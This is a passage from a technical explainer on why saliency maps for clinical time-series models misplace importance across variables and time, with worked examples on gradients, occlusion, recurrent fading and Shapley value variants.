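This comparison suggests that the problem arises when several variables share a time step. However, it rests on a few example maps, and each arrangement needed its own model, which may have learned to use different pixels. Ismail and colleagues warn against concluding that time series should be converted to images, because this often makes the model less accurate and the input larger. They describe the mathematical mechanism behind the failure as an open question.

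A later paper identified the mechanism for one particular type of map. Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022), in *dCAM*, studied class activation maps, which use the output of a convolutional network's last filters instead of gradients. The score at time step $t$ for class $C$ is

$$\mathrm{CAM}_{C,t} = \sum_m w_m^{C} A_{m,t}$$

where $A_{m,t}$ is the output of filter $m$ at that step and $w_m^C$ is the weight that connects the filter to the class. The formula has no index for the variable. A standard convolutional network for time series mixes all the variables in its first layer, so by the last layer there is one score per time step and nothing to divide it by. In recordings of badminton strokes, the map highlighted the same stretch of time for every sensor channel, and a reader could not tell which part of the movement distinguished a smash from a clear.

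Giving each variable its own filters would restore separate rows, but Boniol and colleagues point out that such a network can't learn patterns that involve several variables together. For example, it couldn't learn that a high lactate raises the risk only if the heart rate is also high, as in the earlier toy model.

### How a shared input layer scales a whole column

Gradient maps do have a separate score for each variable, so they need a different explanation. The chain rule explains only some of what the benchmark found. The derivation here is original and does not come from Ismail and colleagues or Boniol and colleagues.

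An LSTM multiplies each column of the record by a matrix of weights, and a transformer usually does the same. The matrix is identical at every time step. If $x_t$ is the column of measurements at time $t$ and $W$ is the matrix, the result is

$$z_t = W x_t$$

and everything the model later does with that column depends on $z_t$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to $z_t$, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to the column as a whole. The gradients for the individual measurements are then

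$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = W^\top g_t$$

and the score of variable $i$ is

$$R_{i,t} = w_i \cdot g_t = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert \cos\theta_{i,t}$$

Here $w_i$ holds the weights for variable $i$ (one column of $W$), and $\theta_{i,t}$ is the angle between $w_i$ and $g_t$. The length of $g_t$ appears in the score of every variable at that time step. If the model responds strongly to hour 3, all the scores at hour 3, including potassium's, grow by the same factor.

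Take a model whose input layer has two outputs, with these weights for the three variables:

| | Lactate | Heart rate | Potassium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Scores at hour 1, with $g = (0.1, 0)$ | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Scores at hour 3, with $g = (2, 0)$ | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Lactate ranks first at both hours. But potassium scores 1.2 at hour 3 and lactate scores 0.10 at hour 1, so potassium looks twelve times as important on the map. On a colour scale from 0 to 2, hour 3 is a bright stripe and hour 1 is almost blank. Comparing scores within an hour is safer here than comparing them across hours.

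The variables can rank differently from hour to hour even though they share a layer. If $g$ were (0, 2) instead of (2, 0), the scores would be 0 for lactate, 1.2 for heart rate and 1.6 for potassium. A variable can also be missing from the stripe if its weights are near zero or at right angles to $g_t$. With three variables and two outputs, the weights can't all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap is unavoidable unless the model ignores a variable. A layer with more outputs than variables can keep all the weights at right angles, but ordinary training does not favor this.

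In a temporal convolutional network, the first filters cover several columns, so each score is a sum of such products and the common factor comes from a few neighbouring steps instead of one. An image network's small filters cover only a few rows at a time, so a potassium cell doesn't share a factor with every other variable in its column. A series with a single variable has no other cells in the column for the factor to inflate. This agrees with the contrast that Ismail and colleagues saw, but it doesn't explain why two variables were enough to degrade the maps, since even a small input layer could keep two variables separate.

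Integrated Gradients has the same common factor, averaged along the path from the reference values, but multiplies it by each cell's distance from its reference:

$$R_{i,t} = (x_{i,t}-x'_{i,t})\; w_i \cdot \bar g_t$$

This can remove the stripe. Suppose the average $\bar g_t$ equals the $g_t$ in the table, potassium at hour 3 is 0.1 units above its reference, and lactate at hour 1 is 2 units above its reference. Potassium's score becomes 0.12 and lactate's becomes 0.20, so lactate now ranks higher.

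This correction has less effect on the benchmark, because the benchmark's noise cells are rarely close to zero. With normally distributed noise, a noise cell is on average 0.80 from zero and an informative cell 1.17, so multiplying by the distance favours informative cells by a factor of only about 1.5. Even so, Integrated Gradients had higher precision than the plain gradient for all four models in the 2021 averages. In a hospital, the benefit depends on the reference values, because a normal potassium result scores near zero only if the reference is also a normal potassium value.

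### Hiding several variables together

Occlusion doesn't use gradients, but it can still produce stripes when an analyst replaces cells as a group. According to the *Feature Ablation* page of Captum, the software library of saliency methods that the benchmark used, all the cells in a group receive the same score. In the page's example, a 4-by-4 grid split into 2-by-2 squares has 16 cells but only four separate scores.

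With the toy model from earlier, whose risk depends only on lactate and heart rate at hour 6, the choice of groups decides whether potassium looks important:

| What occlusion hides at hour 6 | Lactate | Heart rate | Potassium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell at a time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| The whole column | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two neighbouring rows at a time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Hiding the whole column lowers the predicted risk from 40% to 10%, and the software copies that difference of 0.30 into all three cells. Potassium therefore gets a score of 0.30 even though the model never uses it. The score accurately measures what the column contributes, but a reader would naturally think it measures what potassium contributes.

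The last row of the table uses a sliding window, and Captum averages the results for cells that more than one window covers. The first window hides lactate and heart rate, the second hides heart rate and potassium, and both remove the entire effect. If the analyst added sodium as a fourth row, a third window would hide potassium and sodium and change nothing. Potassium's score would fall to 0.15, the average of 0.30 and 0. Its apparent importance therefore depends on which variables are next to it, and their order is often alphabetical or inherited from the database.

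Shapley values have the same problem when an analyst groups the inputs, because Captum adds each group back as a unit and gives every input in the group the same score.

Analysts group cells mainly to save time. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) used 231 variables over 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 cells. Hiding them one by one takes that many model runs for each prediction, while hiding a whole column, or time step, at once takes 2,016. An analyst might instead group cells along a row, such as several carried-forward copies of one lactate result. This doesn't mix variables, but it gives all the hours in the group the same score.

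Ismail and colleagues also grouped cells for occlusion, either within a time step or across several steps. When a group contained both informative and uninformative variables, the map could not show which were which. This grouping explains some of occlusion's low precision in the benchmark, but the gradient methods did not group cells and their maps still had stripes.

### Whether the map or the model is at fault

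In the shared-layer example, potassium at hour 3 has a score of 1.2. The gradient map is faithful to the model, because a small rise in potassium changes the output by 1.2 times that rise. A map like this would still lose precision in the benchmark, because Ismail and colleagues compared maps with the signal they had planted rather than with the model's internal workings.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the inputs that determine the correct label in the data from the inputs that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious pattern. Only comparing a saliency map with the second set tests its faithfulness. The central objection to benchmarks with planted signals in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) is that a saliency method can score poorly because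 of which inputs the model uses. *AttributionLab* (2023) likewise notes that a trained network is not guaranteed to use the planted features.

The usual defence is that if only the planted signal separates the classes, an accurate model probably relies on it. Baer (2026) describes this assumption in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such tests, and explains how it can fail. The process that generates the data may leave other differences between the classes, and the model may learn those. For example, suppose a researcher adds 1 to the value of 36% of the cells in a record and then subtracts the record's mean. All the other cells end up 0.36 lower on average, so the model can use them to identify the class as well.

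Even without such accidents, an accuracy of 95% is weaker evidence than it appears. In the benchmark's simplest data, each informative cell is shifted up or down by 1, depending on the class, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A model that added up only three informative cells would be right 95.8% of the time. A large box has at least 875 informative cells, so a faithful map of that model would leave more than 870 of them blank. Ismail and colleagues acknowledged that a model might not need every informative cell, which is why they included the deletion test.

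Low recall is therefore a poor reason to blame a map. Over-weighting is instead a problem of precision, and a model that used only those three cells would have a very precise map. But an accurate model can also respond to noise. Suppose a model adds up all 2,500 cells with equal weight. If 100 of them (4%) are informative, their combined shift is 100, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2500} = 50$. The signal is two standard deviations from zero, so the model is right 97.7% of the time. Its gradient is the same for every cell, so a faithful map would be one solid colour, with a precision of 4%.

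Training pushes the weights on noise towards zero, so a real network is unlikely to be quite this indiscriminate. But when the box moves, different cells can carry the signal, and the model has to be sensitive to all of them. This may partly explain why the gradient's precision was lower when the large box moved.

Other results from the benchmark also suggest that the models are part of the problem. Ismail and colleagues saw large differences between models but no clear distinction between saliency methods. If the methods were the main problem, ten of them with different definitions of importance should have produced quite different results.

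To test the effect of changing only the model, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo then applied the same saliency methods to models trained with and without a procedure that teaches them to depend less on the inputs with the smallest gradients. During training, the procedure repeatedly replaces those inputs with random values and penalises the model if its output changes. Precision improved in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and method. It rose in all 12 for the convolutional network and the LSTM with input-cell attention, in three of six for the ordinary LSTM, and in only one of six for the transformer. With Integrated Gradients, the convolutional network's advantage over a random map grew from 0.233 to 0.291.

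So at least some of the misplaced importance on the original maps came from how the models had learned. It is hard to tell how much, because the training procedure acts directly on the gradients, which most of these maps display. The procedure could make a map tidier without much change in what the model's prediction depends on.

A cleaner test would use a model whose workings are known from the start. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that synthetic data gives trustworthy answers only when combined with handcrafted models, since many different models can fit the same data equally well. The toy model in the occlusion example is handcrafted and does not include potassium, so the 0.30 that grouped occlusion gives to potassium must be the map's error. The drawback is that people need saliency methods for complicated models that nobody can read directly, a concern that *The Blame Problem in Evaluating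 Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* raises about simple, interpretable models in general.

The repair depends on whether the fault is in the model or the saliency method. If a hospital's model really does respond to potassium whenever lactate is high, a better saliency method would still show this, and the developers would have to change the model. If the stripe comes from hiding whole columns, they can keep the model and recompute the map with smaller groups.

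### Evidence from patient records

The benchmark included one set of real measurements, brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, in which volunteers performed various tasks and a model identified the task. Ismail and colleagues ranked the scores from highest to lowest and found that they fell off roughly exponentially, as in the artificial data. This ranking shows the sizes of the scores but not their positions, so a map with the correct brain regions and a map with misleading stripes could have identical curves. Nobody knew which regions the model should have highlighted.

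In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths in MIMIC-III from 28 vital signs and laboratory results, recorded hourly for 48 hours, and drew saliency maps with several methods. One of these, Feature Importance in Time (FIT), scores a measurement by how far it accounts for the change in the prediction at the same time step. They report that FIT "tends to mark many features within the same time step important". The gradient methods mostly highlighted late hours, and two other methods, including their own, spread their scores more widely over time. They based these descriptions on example maps and did not measure how many of the highlighted variables the model did not need.

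Yadav and Subbian compared 14 methods on the HiRID circulatory-failure task, using the records of two patients who each had more than one episode. The most obvious stripes came from RETAIN, a recurrent model that uses its own attention weights as an explanation. It gave nearly all the variables high scores after the onset of failure. This can easily happen in RETAIN because one of its attention weights multiplies the contributions of every variable at a time step, much as the length of $g_t$ does in a shared input layer. The maps from gradient methods had their highest scores at the current time step and were almost empty before it.

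The stripes in these patients' maps may be partly correct. When a patient's circulation fails, blood pressure drops, lactate and heart rate climb, and staff start or increase several drugs, all within a short time. A model could reasonably use many of those changes at once. Ismail and colleagues knew which variables in the artificial records were noise, but Yadav and Subbian had no such list for their patients and judged the maps by eye.

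The evidence for corrections has a similar gap. *WinTSR* (2024) notes that the one Ismail and colleagues proposed, which scores time steps and variables separately, had not been benchmarked on real-world time series.

Developers can roughly measure this problem on their own patients by adding a row of random numbers to every record before they train the model. The row has no medical meaning, so if the map marks it as important whenever it marks lactate, the importance of the other variables marked at that time is doubtful too. Developers can then replace the row with new random numbers. If the prediction changes, the model has learned to respond to noise, and if it stays the same, the error is in the map.

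## Why maps miss earlier events or change from one time step to the next

A saliency map can also misplace importance across time. The constructed patient's heart rate jumped from 80 to 112 at hour 2 and then settled. If that jump still affects the risk predicted at hour 6, the map for hour 6 should show it, but maps of recurrent networks often leave the early columns almost blank. When a model updates its prediction at every step, the bright cells can move from one map to the next even though the patient has hardly changed. Some of these maps are wrong, while others correctly describe a model that relies on the latest values, and the map alone doesn't show which.

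### How gradients fade in a recurrent network

A recurrent network can carry information from hour 2 to hour 6 only through its internal state. Let $h_t$ be the state after step $t$, $S$ the output after the last step, $T$, and $J_i$ the derivative of the state after step $i$ with respect to the state one step earlier. By the chain rule, the gradient for the measurements at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

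The product in the middle has one factor for every update between the measurement and the prediction. If the state were a single number, each factor would be the share of a small change that survives one update. Suppose each factor is 0.9. In a 48-hour record with hourly columns, a measurement 24 steps before the prediction keeps $0.9^{24}$, or about 8%, of its weight. A measurement from the first hour, 47 steps back, keeps about 0.7%.

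| Retention factor per step | 24 steps back | 47 steps back | 288 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 29% | 9% | 0.00004% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 62% | 5.5% |

The last column covers one day of five-minute steps, as in HiRID. A finer grid makes fading worse unless the network retains more at each step. To keep 8% of a measurement's weight after 24 hours, the network needs a retention factor of 0.9 with hourly steps but 0.991 with five-minute steps.

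The gates of an LSTM slow this fading but don't always stop it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, traced the remaining loss to the forget gate $f_t$, which sets how much of the cell state $c_t$, the network's long-term memory, survives each update. They approximate each factor in the product as $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)f_t$, where $o_t$ is the output gate. This overstates the fading. The cell state passes directly from one step to the next, so along that route the output gate and the tanh term apply only once, at the end, and only the forget gates accumulate:

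$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T\,(1-\tanh^2 c_T)\prod_{i=t+1}^{T} f_i$$

With output gates of 0.5 and forget gates of 1, their approximation at least halves the gradient at every step, but the gradient along the direct route doesn't shrink with distance. Their main conclusion still holds, because the forget gates largely determine how far back the map can reach.

Fading also occurs in state-space models, a newer family that, like older networks, updates a state step by step. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) proves that an input's influence in these models decays exponentially with distance. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) derives the same kind of product for Mamba, a well-known state-space model. A transformer connects time steps directly, so this mechanism can't explain blank early columns on its map.

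### When a blank column is correct

A small gradient for an early value can correctly reflect how little that value affects the output. Suppose a model multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step, adds the new value, and outputs the final state. Raising the first of 48 values by 10 raises the output by only 0.07, so that value's cell in the map should be almost white. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026), a method for explaining anomaly alerts from recurrent networks, relies on the same reasoning that an old input should have a small gradient if the network's gates suppressed it.

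The reasoning fails when a network stores an event like a switch. Suppose a model adds 0.20 to the risk for the rest of the stay once the heart rate has risen by more than 30 beats/min within an hour. The constructed patient's rise of 32 at hour 2 turns the switch on, and no later rise is large enough to do that. A heart rate of 111 or 113 at hour 2 would have produced the same risk, so the gradient there is zero, even though the event accounts for 20 percentage points of the risk. Occlusion detects the event because replacing 112 with 80 turns the switch off. A real network would have a steep slope instead of a jump, so Integrated Gradients could detect the event too, provided the software takes enough steps along the path to land on the slope.

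### An accurate network with an empty map

To test for fading, Ismail and colleagues made artificial records of 100 variables and 100 time steps. They planted the signal in a box of cells, as in their later benchmark. The box covered the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. They then measured the overlap between each record and its gradient map:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

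Here $x_i$ is the value in a cell and $R_i$ its score. The table gives the overlap, with the network's accuracy in brackets:

| Network | Early signal | Middle signal | Late signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| LSTM with attention over its states | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
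| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The most informative result is for the ordinary LSTM with the signal in the middle. It was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have carried information across the 30 steps of noise after the box. Yet the overlap was 0.000, and an example map for these data is bright only in the last few steps, which contained only noise. A few cells near the end of the box would have been enough for an accurate classification, but the map didn't highlight those either.

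The empty map for the early signal is much weaker evidence, because the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, and so had not learned to use the signal. Training depends on the same backward flow of gradients as the map. If the gradients fade before they reach the first 30 steps, the network can't learn from those steps.

Even the best overlaps in the table look low, partly because the measure compares the scores with every value in the record, including the noise. A perfect map therefore falls far short of 1. If the middle box covered 40 variables, a map with a score of 1 in every informative cell and 0 elsewhere would reach only about 0.14.

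### Letting the network look back directly

Input-cell attention, the solution that Ismail and colleagues propose, gives the LSTM access to all the columns so far at every step. The network computes

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

where $X_t$ holds the columns up to step $t$, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold learned weights. Each row of $A_t$ is a set of attention weights over the time steps, so each row of $M_t$ is a weighted average of columns. The LSTM receives $M_t$ instead of the latest column alone. A gradient can then travel from the last step straight to an early column without passing through the long product. The network needs this access throughout the record: when Ismail and colleagues added it to only the last ten steps, the scores extended further back but still faded.

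To make this change, a hospital would have to retrain its model, and the new map would describe the retrained network, not the original. Input-cell attention was also less accurate than ordinary attention over the LSTM's states when the box was in a different place in each record (77.6% compared with 100%). Each attention weight multiplies a whole column, which can produce vertical stripes in the map.

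Ismail and colleagues also tested the method on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, with 360 brain regions as variables. Each record had 38 time steps in which a volunteer did a gambling or memory task, followed by 10 steps of rest, and the network had to identify the task. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, so a good map should mostly give those periods low scores. Rest made up 21% of each record but contained more than 70% of the cells scored in the top 10% for the LSTM.

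Removing those cells lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%, while removing the top cells from the network with input-cell attention lowered that network's accuracy by 9.5%. The second network may simply be more fragile. Ismail and colleagues also removed from the LSTM the cells that the other network's map had picked out, and the LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%. The LSTM therefore depended more on cells that its own map had ranked lower, which is good evidence that the map ranked the cells wrongly.

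### A new map every five minutes

Models that update their predictions add another difficulty. In the HiRID study by Yadav and Subbian, the model updates its prediction of circulatory failure every five minutes for a week. A method that makes a separate map for each prediction produces 2,016 maps for one patient, with about 939 million scores in total. They compared the maps for steps 199 and 200 for Patient A, and for steps 1,099 and 1,100 for Patient B.

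The gradient maps, including those based on Shapley values, were nearly empty before the current step and also differed greatly between adjacent steps. Yadav and Subbian considered such large changes implausible, because a patient who is already in circulatory failure should not change much in five minutes. That premise is reasonable, since episodes in the original HiRID study, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, lasted 320 minutes on average, or 64 steps. Yadav and Subbian also point out that there is no agreed way to combine the maps. An analyst could, for example, average them or merge them over a rolling window.

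Besides the small sample and the judgement by eye, the choice of time steps is a problem. Both patients were already in circulatory failure, but the benchmark's task calls for predictions only when a patient is not in failure. The model was probably trained without labels for such steps, so it is unclear what its output means there or what a map of that output explains.

### Maps that favour the latest values

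The model in the HiRID study is a transformer, so the repeated multiplication in a recurrent network can't explain why its maps were empty before the current step. Perhaps the current step really was what mattered. Yèche and colleagues trained decision trees on the same task using only data from the current step. The trees' area under the precision-recall curve was 38.9 out of 100 (guessing would score about 4), while four deep-learning models with the full history scored between 32.6 and 36.8. Giving the trees each variable's past minimum, maximum and mean didn't help, and shortening the history didn't hurt the transformer or the convolutional network.

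For respiratory failure, however, information about the past raised the trees' score from 58.5 to 60.4, and cutting the history too short made both deep-learning models worse. A map that is bright only in the last column is therefore more plausible for circulatory failure than for respiratory failure.

The last column can also contain old results carried forward from earlier time steps. A model can use these copies instead of the original measurements, and the map then highlights the copies. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in patient monitoring, where standard methods can give high scores to filled-in values at the latest step when a clinician wants to know which actual measurement mattered.

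How strongly a map favours recent values also depends on the model. In *DynSurvX*, Nguyen and Guilloux (2026) applied one Shapley-based method to three survival models, using simulated patients for whom they could calculate how much each period should matter. One model's maps put too much weight on recent values, and another's spread the importance too evenly. The third model predicted survival best, and its maps came closest to the calculated pattern. On real breast cancer records, the three models predicted about equally well, but their maps still distributed importance differently over time. Nguyen and Guilloux caution that when a model predicts poorly, it is unclear whether the model or the explanation is at fault. The same problem applies to the LSTM that was right 53.4% of the time.

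### Comparing and combining successive maps

Two maps can look very different even if the model applies the same rule at both steps. Suppose a model looks only at the last two hours of lactate:

$$\text{risk}_t = 0.10 + 0.10\,(\text{lactate}_t - 1) + 0.05\,(\text{lactate}_{t-1} - 1)$$

For the constructed patient, the predicted risk is 19% at hour 5 and 44% at hour 6. With a reference lactate of 1.0, Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

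| | Lactate at hour 4 | Lactate at hour 5 | Lactate at hour 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for hour 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | not yet measured | 0.09 |
| Map for hour 6 | no longer used | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Difference | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.30 | +0.25 |

The brightest cell moves from hour 5 to hour 6. In both maps the latest lactate matters most and the one before it matters a little, but the maps look inconsistent when compared cell by cell. Any map that concentrates on the current step shifts by one column at each new prediction, which probably explains some of the change that Yadav and Subbian saw. A fairer comparison would line up the maps by time before the prediction, or compare the totals for each variable.

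The bottom row of the table breaks down the 25-point rise in risk. The new lactate result added 30 percentage points, the hour-5 result's contribution fell by 4 as it aged, and the hour-4 result's 1 point was lost when it dropped out. Kim and colleagues prove that this subtraction works for any linear method whose scores add up to the prediction's difference from a fixed reference. A method is linear if its map of the difference between two outputs equals the difference between their maps. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions. Subtraction gave misleading results with one method that learns a mask over the record. For such methods, Kim and colleagues treat the change in the prediction as the output to be explained.

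Explaining the change is useful because the meaning of a prediction can depend on the patient's previous risk. A sepsis risk of 50% is good news for a patient who was at 90% and bad news for one who was at 10%. If a patient's risk falls from 90% to 70%, a clinician may want to know what improved, but an ordinary map may still highlight what makes the risk high. *DeltaSHAP*, a Shapley-based method for patient monitoring, also explains changes between consecutive predictions.

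Averaging a measurement's scores instead shows how much it mattered over a series of predictions. Lactate at hour 5 has an average score of 0.06 in the two maps. Kim and colleagues use such an average in some of their tests. Averaging suits a review of a past stay better than a bedside display, because it needs predictions made after the measurement. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out in the average. A developer looking for early warning signs could use the average, while a clinician responding to a sudden alarm would need the difference.

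### Scores on measurements from the future

Yadav and Subbian report that occlusion, ablation and permutation maps often gave scores to measurements taken after the prediction. They regard this as a failure of those methods. But they had designed the model to be causal, with a mask that stops each prediction from using later time steps. If the output $f_t$ depends only on columns up to $t$, replacing a value at any later step $s$ changes nothing:

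$$f_t(x) - f_t(x_{s \to x'}) = 0 \quad \text{for } s > t$$

The gradient for that value is also zero, so nearly half of the 939 million scores for each patient should be zero. Any other result indicates an error.

A map labelled hour 4 may wrongly include a lactate result from hour 5 because the analyst explained the wrong target, such as the last prediction or the sum of all predictions. If that target includes the prediction at hour 6, the hour 5 result can affect it. Grouping may also cause this error. If occlusion hides hours 3 to 5 together, the software gives hour 5 the same score as the hours that mattered.

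A third possibility is that the model's output varies at random, for example because dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is still active when the model makes predictions. Two runs on the same record then give different predictions, and every cell can get a noisy score. Yadav and Subbian say some of their maps resemble Gaussian noise, which would fit this explanation but doesn't establish it.

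Finally, the model may be using future measurements. Yadav and Subbian's model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 68.1, compared with 34.8 for a standard transformer with 57 times as many parameters. It is based on a network that Zhang and Yan, in *Crossformer*, designed to read a time series in segments. If a segment covers several steps and the mask blocks only later segments, a prediction near the start of a segment could use measurements from its end. This is a conjecture, and a better design could also explain the improvement. But if there is such a leak, the saliency scores on future measurements are faithful and the model needs to be fixed.

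A developer can check for this with a few model runs:

1. Run the same record twice and confirm that the prediction at time $t$ is identical.
2. Replace all measurements after $t$ with other values and run the model again. If the prediction at $t$ changes, information is leaking from the future.
3. If the prediction stays the same but the map still has scores after $t$, look for an error in the target, the grouping or the code that draws the map.

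The replacement should happen in the raw record, before anyone fills in missing values. Linear interpolation uses later results to fill earlier cells, and the model's causal mask can't block information that is already in those cells.

### Smooth maps are not necessarily better

Yadav and Subbian also criticise maps, such as those from FIT, whose scores change abruptly over time. They argue that importance should change gradually because intensive-care data usually follow smooth trends.

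Importance can still change abruptly when the data change smoothly. The definition of circulatory failure uses sharp thresholds, such as a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg. A model that learns this threshold may respond little while the pressure falls from 80 to 70, then strongly as it passes 65. *GARLIC* (2026), which presents a model with built-in importance scores for intensive-care records, found that the model reacted strongly to abrupt changes and that periods of high importance usually coincided with sharp shifts in the predicted risk.

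Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks partly because they produced smoother maps. One of the two masking methods they favour explicitly optimises for smoothness, so a smooth map from it is not evidence that the model's reliance on the data changes smoothly over time. If a model relies only on the latest lactate result, a faithful map has one bright cell, and smoothing it would give importance to hours the model ignores.

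## How correlated and repeated measurements share or shift importance

Many of a patient's measurements are closely related. Lactate at hour 5 usually predicts lactate at hour 6 well, and systolic, diastolic and mean arterial pressure all describe the same pressure wave. When inputs overlap like this, a saliency map can divide the importance among them in more than one defensible way.

Suppose a hospital's database calculates mean pressure with the usual formula, (systolic + 2 × diastolic)/3. Model A adds 0.01 to the predicted risk for every mmHg by which the mean pressure is below 90. Model B ignores the mean pressure column and works out the same number from the other two. For a patient with a blood pressure of 90/45, compared with a reference patient at 120/75, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give these scores:

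| | Systolic | Diastolic | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |

The two models give every patient in the database the same risk. Each map is faithful to its model, but a clinician who saw only the map for model B might conclude that mean pressure doesn't matter.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

A Shapley value averages the effect of revealing an input, so the analyst has to decide what the model's output is while other inputs are still hidden. One option is to fill the hidden inputs with values from the whole cohort, whatever the known values are:

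$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the patient's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the hidden ones. The other option is to fill them with values that are typical of patients who share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Replacing inputs independently gives what the literature calls interventional or marginal Shapley values. Conditioning on the known values gives observational or conditional ones.

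A small example shows the difference. Let $x_1$ be a patient's earlier lactate and $x_2$ the current one, both measured from their means, so that both average zero. The model uses only the current value, $f = x_2$. Across patients, the current value is on average 0.8 times the earlier one. For a patient with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 2$, the expected output is:

| Known values | Independent replacement | Conditioning |
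|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier lactate only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Current lactate only | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

With conditioning, the earlier lactate adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.8. The current lactate adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.2. With independent replacement, the earlier lactate scores 0 and the current lactate scores 2.

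*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) would call the scores (0, 2) true to the model, because the model doesn't use the earlier lactate, and the scores (0.8, 1.2) true to the data, because the earlier lactate was already a good reason to expect a high current one.

Conditioning can also colour cells when the prediction is average. If the current lactate had returned to its mean, the output would be zero, as for the average patient. Independent replacement would leave both cells white. Conditioning would score the earlier lactate +0.8, because it raises the expected output, and the current lactate −0.8, because it brings the expected output back to zero.

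### Which kind to use

In 2019, researchers published opposing views on whether Shapley values should be conditional. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argued for conditioning in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They warned that Kernel SHAP, which replaces inputs independently, "may give very wrong explanations" when inputs are related, and they extended it to estimate conditional Shapley values. In one simulation with ten skewed variables, their best method reduced the average error from 1.182 to 0.199. They measured that error against conditional Shapley values, so the simulation shows that independent replacement approximates conditioning poorly but doesn't test whether conditioning is what a user wants.

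In their example with real data, a model predicted mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank balances and transactions. For one customer, the same group of variables raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional method but lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued for independent replacement. In their example, a model reads only one of two yes-or-no inputs that always agree, yet conditioning gives each input half the importance. They argued that removing an input should leave the others unchanged because each input is a separate cause of the model's output. An analyst can change one input without changing the other, even when the two measurements are linked in the patient's body.

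Chen, Janizek and colleagues concluded that the choice between independent replacement and conditioning depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality in 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Independent replacement gave body mass index no importance, while conditioning gave it some and lowered the scores of the other variables. Conditioning is therefore misleading for someone who wants to know which variables the model uses, but it could help someone check whether a model reconstructs a sensitive variable, such as ethnicity, that its developers deliberately excluded.

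They also tried both kinds on two practical tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-scored inputs to their means and measured how far the predicted risk fell. Independent replacement did much better. This was almost guaranteed because the model was linear, and for a linear model, independent replacement scores an input by exactly how much the output changes when that input is set to its mean.

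The other task used gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 than independent replacement did. The model used only a few genes from each group of related ones, and independent replacement assigned no importance to the others. Chen, Janizek and colleagues got a similar benefit by training a different linear model that spreads its weights over related genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while computing the conditional scores took six hours.

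A hospital that wants to check its own model should therefore usually start with independent replacement. Conditioning suits researchers looking for measurements that carry information about an illness. A map made by conditioning needs a clear label, because most readers will assume that the model used any cell shown in red.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which separates an input's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect through other inputs. In the lactate example, if a high lactate at one hour caused a high lactate at the next, the earlier value would get a score of 0.8, all of it indirect. If both were only signs of the same underlying shock, changing the earlier lactate would not change the later one, so the earlier value would get zero. The analyst has to know which is true, and that is often uncertain with intensive-care data.

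### Records that no patient could have

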